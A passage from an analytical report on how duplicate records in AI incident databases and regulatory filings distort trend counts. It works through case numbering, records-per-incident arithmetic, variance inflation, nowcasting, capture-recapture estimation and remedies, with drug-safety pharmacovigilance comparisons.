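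The authorities could go further and publish the case numbers they received each year, without other details. The three annual totals in the earlier example could represent anything from 6 to 15 distinct incidents, but with the case numbers an analyst could count them exactly. With so few incidents, however, readers might guess which number belonged to a famous case and learn where the developer had filed. If that risk were too great, the authorities could compare the case numbers privately and publish only a joint total of distinct incidents.

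If each filing receives one number, the company that files largely decides what counts as one incident. Northmere could describe its two database deletions in one EU report and receive one number for both. Drug companies have much less control over the count because each case concerns one patient.

Officials should therefore be able to split or combine incidents however the developer filed them. They could add a suffix for each event, so that the deletions became EU-9M2T.1 and EU-9M2T.2. An analyst could then count either shared numbers or separate events. This would work only if filings had to list each event with its date and victim, because an official can't split a report that mentions only "several deletions".

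Members of the public and journalists usually won't know the case number, so AI authorities would still need people and software to find matching reports by comparing their contents. VigiBase has the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

EMA's medical literature service offers a partial solution for press coverage. The agency searches selected journals on behalf of drug companies and enters the cases it finds, so that several companies don't each report the same article. The service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years. An AI authority, or AIID's editors working with one, could similarly attach news articles to incident numbers.

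This would require someone to make the number public, which a developer could do when announcing an incident. If OpenAI had done so on 21 July 2026, AIM's software could have grouped later articles about the Hugging Face attack that quoted the number, no matter when they appeared. The number would not have helped with AIM's entry of 20 July, which predates the announcement, or with articles that didn't quote it.

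## How double counting changes an incident trend

Without a shared number, some duplicates will remain in any merged database. They always inflate the total, but they distort the growth rate only if the share of duplicates changes over time.

### Records per incident

The number of rows in a merged database is the product of two quantities:

Records counted = incidents × records per incident

Records per incident is the average number of records left in the merged database for each real incident. If this average is two every year, a rise from 10 incidents to 13 appears as a rise from 20 records to 26. Each year's total is twice as high as it should be, but growth is 30% on either count.

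Suppose instead that an official merges news records with state filings for 2026 and 2027, and that ten incidents occur each year. In both years, all ten make the news and developers report eight of them to California. New York's reporting duty begins in 2027, and developers report eight of that year's incidents there as well.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 | 0% |
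| News records | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| California filings | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| New York filings | 0 | 8 | – |
| All records | 18 | 26 | 44% |
| After removing 60% of the surplus | 13.2 | 16.4 | 24% |
| After removing 90% of the surplus | 10.8 | 11.6 | 7% |

Records per incident rise from 1.8 to 2.6, so the 44% growth in records comes entirely from the new law. Each of the 10 incidents per year needs only one record, so the surplus is 8 records in 2026 and 16 in 2027. A program that removes 60% of the surplus in both years still leaves growth of 24%, because the remaining 40% is larger in 2027. It would have to remove about 94% to bring the false growth below 5%.

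Duplication can also hide a real increase. If incidents rose from 10 to 13 while records per incident fell from 2.6 to 2, there would be 26 records in both years. Records per incident could fall if developers began to follow a federal standard instead of filing separately in each state.

Databases more often publish a duplicate rate than a figure for records per incident. If *d* is the share of records that are surplus, then:

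Records per incident = 1 / (1 − *d*)

When *d* is small, changes in it have little effect on the trend. A rise from 2.5% to 5% creates false growth of less than 3%. In the example of the two states, *d* rises from 44% to 62%. Drug reports taken from published literature can have duplication rates that high. Kiguba and colleagues cite rates of 66% to 87% among such reports at the FDA in early 2021.

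Errors in linked data generally do more damage when they are associated with the variable under study, according to *Reflections on modern methods*, a guide to such errors. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* tested this by simulating infection rates in two intensive care units. Random errors in both units' data had little effect on the difference between their rates. When the errors occurred in only one unit's data, its rate looked too low and the difference too large. For a trend, the variable under study is the year, so an analyst should worry most about anything that changes duplication from one year to the next.

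The number of reports can change when the mix of incidents changes, even if the number of incidents stays the same. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in AIID, with 565 reports (7.5 per incident), and 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports (3.8 per incident). At those rates, if there were 100 incidents each year and the number involving vehicles fell from 50 to 25, with deepfakes making up the rest, the number of reports would fall by 17%.

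### When a few incidents produce most of the records

Duplicates also make a count look more precise than it is. Analysts often treat a yearly count as a Poisson variable, meaning a count of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so the standard error is estimated as the square root of the count. But duplicate records are not independent, because one incident adds all its records to the total.

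Suppose 90% of incidents yield two records and 10% yield 12. The average is 3 records per incident, and the average of the squares is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 12² = 18. If the number of incidents is itself a Poisson variable with mean λ, then:

Variance of the record count = λ × average of (records per incident)² = 18λ

If the same number of records were independent, their count would be Poisson with a variance of 3λ. The true variance is 18λ, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times (√(18/3)) what an analyst who assumed independence would calculate.

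With ten incidents a year, the analyst would expect 30 records with a standard error of 5.5, but the correct standard error is 13.4. A rise from 30 records to 50 would look statistically significant at 2.2 standard errors, when it is actually only 0.9. Two incidents receiving heavy coverage instead of the ordinary amount would be enough to cause it. Having the same number of records for every incident would leave the growth rate correct but still make it look more certain than it is. With exactly three records per incident, the analyst would understate the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

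Twelve records for one incident is plausible, since AIM has at least that many entries on the Hugging Face attack. In drug safety, *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* mentions cases from the literature that appear 2 to 10 times in the FDA's data. The study excluded every report that came from a publication, which removed about 2% to 3% of the records. An analyst of AI incidents can't do the same, because news articles are the main source.

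A single patient seems to have caused a false alarm in one drug safety study. Tian and colleagues searched the FDA's reports for reactions to four cancer drugs and found 16 reports of lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a rare lung disease, in patients taking niraparib. They measured the link with a reporting odds ratio. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines this as the odds that a report of the reaction names the drug, divided by the odds that a report of any other reaction does. A ratio of 1 means no association, and the ratio for niraparib and the lung disease was 471.

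Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, investigated the 16 reports. They work for GSK, which sells niraparib, so they had an interest in the answer, but they published the details on which it rests:

1. Tian and colleagues had removed duplicates by identification number, which does not catch copies filed under new numbers.
2. The FDA's public dashboard showed 14 reports. A commercial program that uses the hit-miss model reduced the number to six.
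3. Schilder and colleagues obtained the six reports through a freedom of information request. All six gave the same country, treatment dates, medical history and niraparib batch number. Three gave the patient's age, weight and reaction date, which also matched.
4. GSK's own safety database had one such case, and its details matched too.

The patient had taken seven suspected drugs. Niraparib's manufacturer filed one of the six reports. Other companies filed the other five, apparently because the patient had also taken their products.

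Replacing 16 reports with one would divide the ratio by roughly 16, to about 29. That still looks alarming, because the disease is so rare that any report of it stands out. Removing the duplicates shows that the evidence against niraparib came from one patient, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe. With only one report, screening methods that require at least three, the minimum that EMA (2017) mentions, would not have flagged the association.

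Deduplication software does not always prevent duplicate reports from creating a false signal. *‘Extreme Duplication’ in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes one such signal, which appeared during a demonstration of a commercial product. Most of the reports behind it were duplicates, although the product included tools for detecting them.

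### How late coverage spreads one incident over several months

Many analysts date each record by when it was published or filed. Suppose two incidents occur in each of January, February and March, and none after that. Each incident produces three records in the month it occurs, two in the next month and one in the month after that.

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
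| Incidents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Records by publication date | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| After merging duplicates within each month | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The number of records doubles between January and March, although the rate of incidents is constant. If a safety measure stopped the incidents at the end of March, the number of records would decline gradually until May, and an analyst might conclude that the measure took two months to work. A program that merges duplicates only within the same month reduces the 36 records to 18, but there were only six incidents, and the false rise becomes steeper.

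AIM's entries on the Hugging Face attack, dated from July to September, have this problem. Databases whose editors look for old cases have a different one. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that AIID added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026, many for earlier events that the editors had missed. He had been searching news and fact-checking services in southeastern Europe. A chart of incidents by the date AIID added them would make his search look like a surge in AI harm.

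Dating each incident by when it happened solves both problems but makes recent months look too quiet, since some of their incidents have yet to reach the database. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which scales up recent counts using past delays:

Expected final count = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point

If 60% of incidents normally reach the database within three months, an analyst who has 12 at that point would expect 20 in the end. Delays vary greatly by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues, who applied nowcasting to AIID, found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. These two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late additions can raise a mean a great deal, but Abraham and colleagues were right to correct each type separately. Nowcasting also assumes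 that each incident counts once. If late duplicates remain in the data, the analyst will mistake them for late incidents and scale up the recent months too far.

### Estimating unseen incidents from the overlap of two lists

Deduplication can count only incidents on at least one list. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method through its original use in biology. A biologist catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later catches a second sample. The share of tagged animals in the second sample indicates what share of the population the first sample included. If few have tags, the population must be much larger than either sample.

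In the simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the number of matches:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose California's list has six incidents and New York's has five, with four on both. California has 80% of New York's incidents, so it presumably has about 80% of all incidents, and the total is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, which matched two lists of crash victims in Bamako, Mali, used the Chapman estimator instead because it works better with small samples:

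*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (7 × 6 / 5) − 1 = 7.4

The two lists contain seven distinct incidents, so the estimate implies that almost none went unreported. But this result depends heavily on the matching. The next table shows what the official would conclude after finding more or fewer matches. The standard errors come from the variance formula in the Bamako study.

| Matches found | Distinct incidents on the lists | Chapman estimate | Standard error |
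|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one wrong merge) | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 4 (correct) | 7 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 (one missed match) | 8 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 (two missed matches) | 9 | 13.0 | 3.7 |

Missing two matches adds two incidents to a simple count but 5.6 to the capture–recapture estimate. A single wrong merge is more misleading because it produces an estimate with no apparent uncertainty. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which incidents reach each list, but not for matching mistakes. To limit such mistakes, the researchers in Bamako first ran a program that scored pairs of records, then tried to match all the leftover records by hand.

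Even perfect matching would not make the method reliable for these filings, because the method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on California's list is no more likely than any other to be on New York's. But the same developer usually files both reports, and the same lawyers decide whether the incident qualifies, so if they decide it doesn't, neither state receives a report.

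Suppose there are 20 incidents. Ten happen at careful developers, which report 90% of their incidents to each of two states, and ten at careless ones, which report 20%. Each state receives 11 incidents on average, and about 8.5 are on both lists. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14, which is about six too low. Separate estimates for the two groups would give the right answer, as long as the filings were independent within each group. But the careless developers would have an average of only 0.4 incidents on both lists, far too few for a usable estimate.

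If New York's list is a subset of California's, as the legal texts suggest, the Chapman estimate is six no matter how many incidents the developers concealed from both states.

Researchers who merged aviation accident data had to abandon capture–recapture for a similar reason. They had planned to compare their database with two global lists of accidents, but had already imported both lists into it. As *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) explains, the overlap would have measured only how their software read the files. More complex models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but can't make a list independent of a database that contains it. The same problem arises with AIM and AIID if one has copied cases from the other. Even without copying, both rely on news coverage, so an incident that no journalist noticed will probably be missing from both.

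Other errors push the estimate up. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns that if a database records only the first few sources for each event, the overlap between sources will look too small. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* cites a proof that when only one of two lists contains false cases, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by that list's precision. If 80% of AIM's entries and all of the other list's entries were genuine incidents, the estimate would be 25% too high. An official can't assume that these errors will offset the undercount caused by incidents that neither developers nor journalists report, so a capture–recapture total for AI incidents deserves little weight.

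### What published AI trends count

The clearest published example of duplication in an AI incident trend concerns chatbots and self-harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIM and AIID for US incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They read the results and separated individual cases from composite stories, which discuss the problem in general. They also used survey and company data to estimate how many conversations failed in this way.

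| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 / 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |

In AIM, the number of entries per case rose from 8 to about 26. The apparent 9.6-fold growth is therefore a threefold rise in cases multiplied by a 3.2-fold rise in entries per case. Some of the extra entries were composite stories rather than duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two, but they say AIM has many more of both than AIID. The threefold rise is also weak evidence of a trend, because it rests on one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

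The estimate of harmful conversations has a different weakness, because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. But it can show changes in the share of conversations that go wrong, which no count of incidents can. Conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

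At AAAI, an AI research conference held in January 2026, OECD researchers reported that the number of incidents in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable (OECD, 2026). AIM's front page says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

AIM grew from about 14,857 entries in mid-May 2026, according to the OECD, to 19,011 in mid-November, or roughly 690 a month. In 2025 it added about 330 a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The faster growth does not show that incidents have doubled, because the total also includes hazards and duplicates. The OECD has also been reprocessing news from before November 2024, so some of the new entries may describe old events. As an example of duplication, on 12 November AIM had one entry on suspected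 cheating with AI glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam and another on suspected cheating in that exam and a law school exam.

Could duplication explain the stable share? The share depends on two multipliers:

Share = (incidents × entries per incident) / (all AI news events × entries per event)

If both multipliers change by the same factor, they cancel in the share, making it more trustworthy than the total. That is plausible, because AIM gets both figures from Event Registry, whose software splits long-running stories of every kind. But incidents may have unusually many follow-up stories, such as lawsuits and investigations, while coverage of a product launch soon ends. AIM also tries to merge repeated incidents, but the OECD describes no similar step for other AI news.

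Suppose one year has 1,000 distinct AI news events, including 50 incidents, and the next has 2,000, including 70 incidents. The true share of events that are incidents falls from 5% to 3.5%. If the average number of entries per incident rises from 1.4 to 2, and all other events have one entry each, AIM would show 70 incidents among 1,020 events in the first year and 140 among 2,070 in the second. The share would appear to be about 7% in both years, and the number of incidents would appear to double when it had risen by only 40%.

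Duplication could therefore produce the pattern that the OECD found, but nobody appears to have published AIM's entries per incident for each year, so there is no way to tell whether it did. A simpler explanation is that journalists are writing more about AI in general, including its failures. Under either explanation, the share doesn't measure risk, because it can fall when companies launch more products even if the number of people harmed is rising.

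The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) compares topics instead of totals. It sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and synthetic media, and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a declining share and some intermittent attention. The paper describes media coverage, so repeated reports of one incident belong in its data, but they can mislead a reader who treats the shares as frequencies of harm. If 10 of 100 incidents are cyberattacks and one of them has 12 entries while every other incident has one, cyberattacks make up 19% of entries but 10% of incidents. The intermittent themes are the most likely to reflect such cases, because one famous incident can receive heavy coverage for several months and then disappear from the news.

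AIID's trend is less susceptible to duplication because its editors group reports by incident. TIME reported that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. Duplicates are unlikely to explain much of the increase, but media attention and more thorough searching could.

A news-based trend can be inaccurate even when reports are grouped correctly. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's autonomous vehicle incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late reporting raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. AIID had at most four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. Most of the difference comes from journalists' choices about which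 crashes are newsworthy, which deduplication cannot correct.

### Remedies for trend analysis

Using a fixed set of sources is the best remedy for the false growth of 44% in the two-state example. If the official leaves out New York's filings, both years have 18 records and the count doesn't grow. This also removes any incident reported only to New York, so the official could start a second series in 2027 that includes New York. But a source can change without changing its name. AIID's searches in southeastern Europe effectively added new sources, and AIM replaced its whole method in November 2024.

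Dating incidents by when they occurred puts late reports in the right month but doesn't remove duplicates. To compare years fairly, an analyst should also allow the same amount of time for each year's reports to arrive, for instance by comparing the 2026 incidents known at the end of 2027 with the 2027 incidents known at the end of 2028. This takes a year longer than nowcasting but requires no assumption about reporting delays. The analyst also needs dated copies of the database, because the live version doesn't show what it contained a year earlier.

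Publishing counts of both records and incidents lets readers calculate the number of records per incident. If that number rose from 1.8 to 2.6, they would know that the growth in records overstated the growth in incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 child-related incidents from the public databases AIM, AIID and AIAAIC, acknowledges that these databases may record related events separately and cautions that its figures are counts of reported incidents. That warning is useful, but a second count with repeated records merged would show how much the repetition changes the figures.

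Nobody needs to deduplicate all of AIM to estimate this. An analyst could draw a random sample of entries, search for every other entry on the same incident, and calculate:

Incidents ≈ total entries × average of (1 / entries on the same incident)

Sampling entries and searching for others about the same event would give an estimate of how many distinct events a database contains. Each of 12 entries on one attack would count as a twelfth, so together they would count as one incident. The average across 200 sampled entries would be accurate to within about 0.07, with 95% confidence. If the average were 0.6, AIM's 19,011 entries would represent about 11,400 distinct incidents and hazards, give or take 1,300. Repeating the estimate for each year would show whether duplication had changed, which the OECD's trends don't show. The estimate would be too high if the search missed some related entries.

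Rerunning the whole series when the matching program changes prevents better software from being mistaken for improved safety. Suppose the official's program removes 60% of the surplus in 2026 and a better one removes 90% in 2027. The count appears to fall by 12%, from 13.2 to 11.6, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. Running the better program on both years gives 10.8 and 11.6.

Such changes are unavoidable. Kiguba and colleagues recommend retuning detection programs as the available fields change. The OECD is right to reprocess older news, but AIM's series will mix two methods until that work is complete. Rerunning detection also requires the original records, which is another reason to keep duplicates after merging them. The new program may still do worse on old records if they lack fields that later ones have.

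Showing results at a strict and a loose matching threshold reveals how much the trend depends on the matching. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* similarly recommends working out the best and worst cases for each kind of linkage error. In the official's data, the strict threshold might remove 60% of the surplus without any wrong merges. The loose one might remove 95% but wrongly merge away one incident in 2026 and two in 2027. Wrong merges would probably increase like this because 18 records form 153 pairs and 26 records form 325.

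| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13.2 | 16.4 | +24% |
| Loose | 9.4 | 8.8 | −6% |

The official should not claim from these results that incidents are rising or falling. The true change of zero lies between the two figures here, but in other cases it could lie outside them. When the 2017 version of vigiMatch wrongly flagged thousands of reports from one African country, a slightly stricter or looser threshold might have produced similar errors. If the two thresholds give trends in different directions in a small database, the official should read the pairs that were flagged under only one of them.
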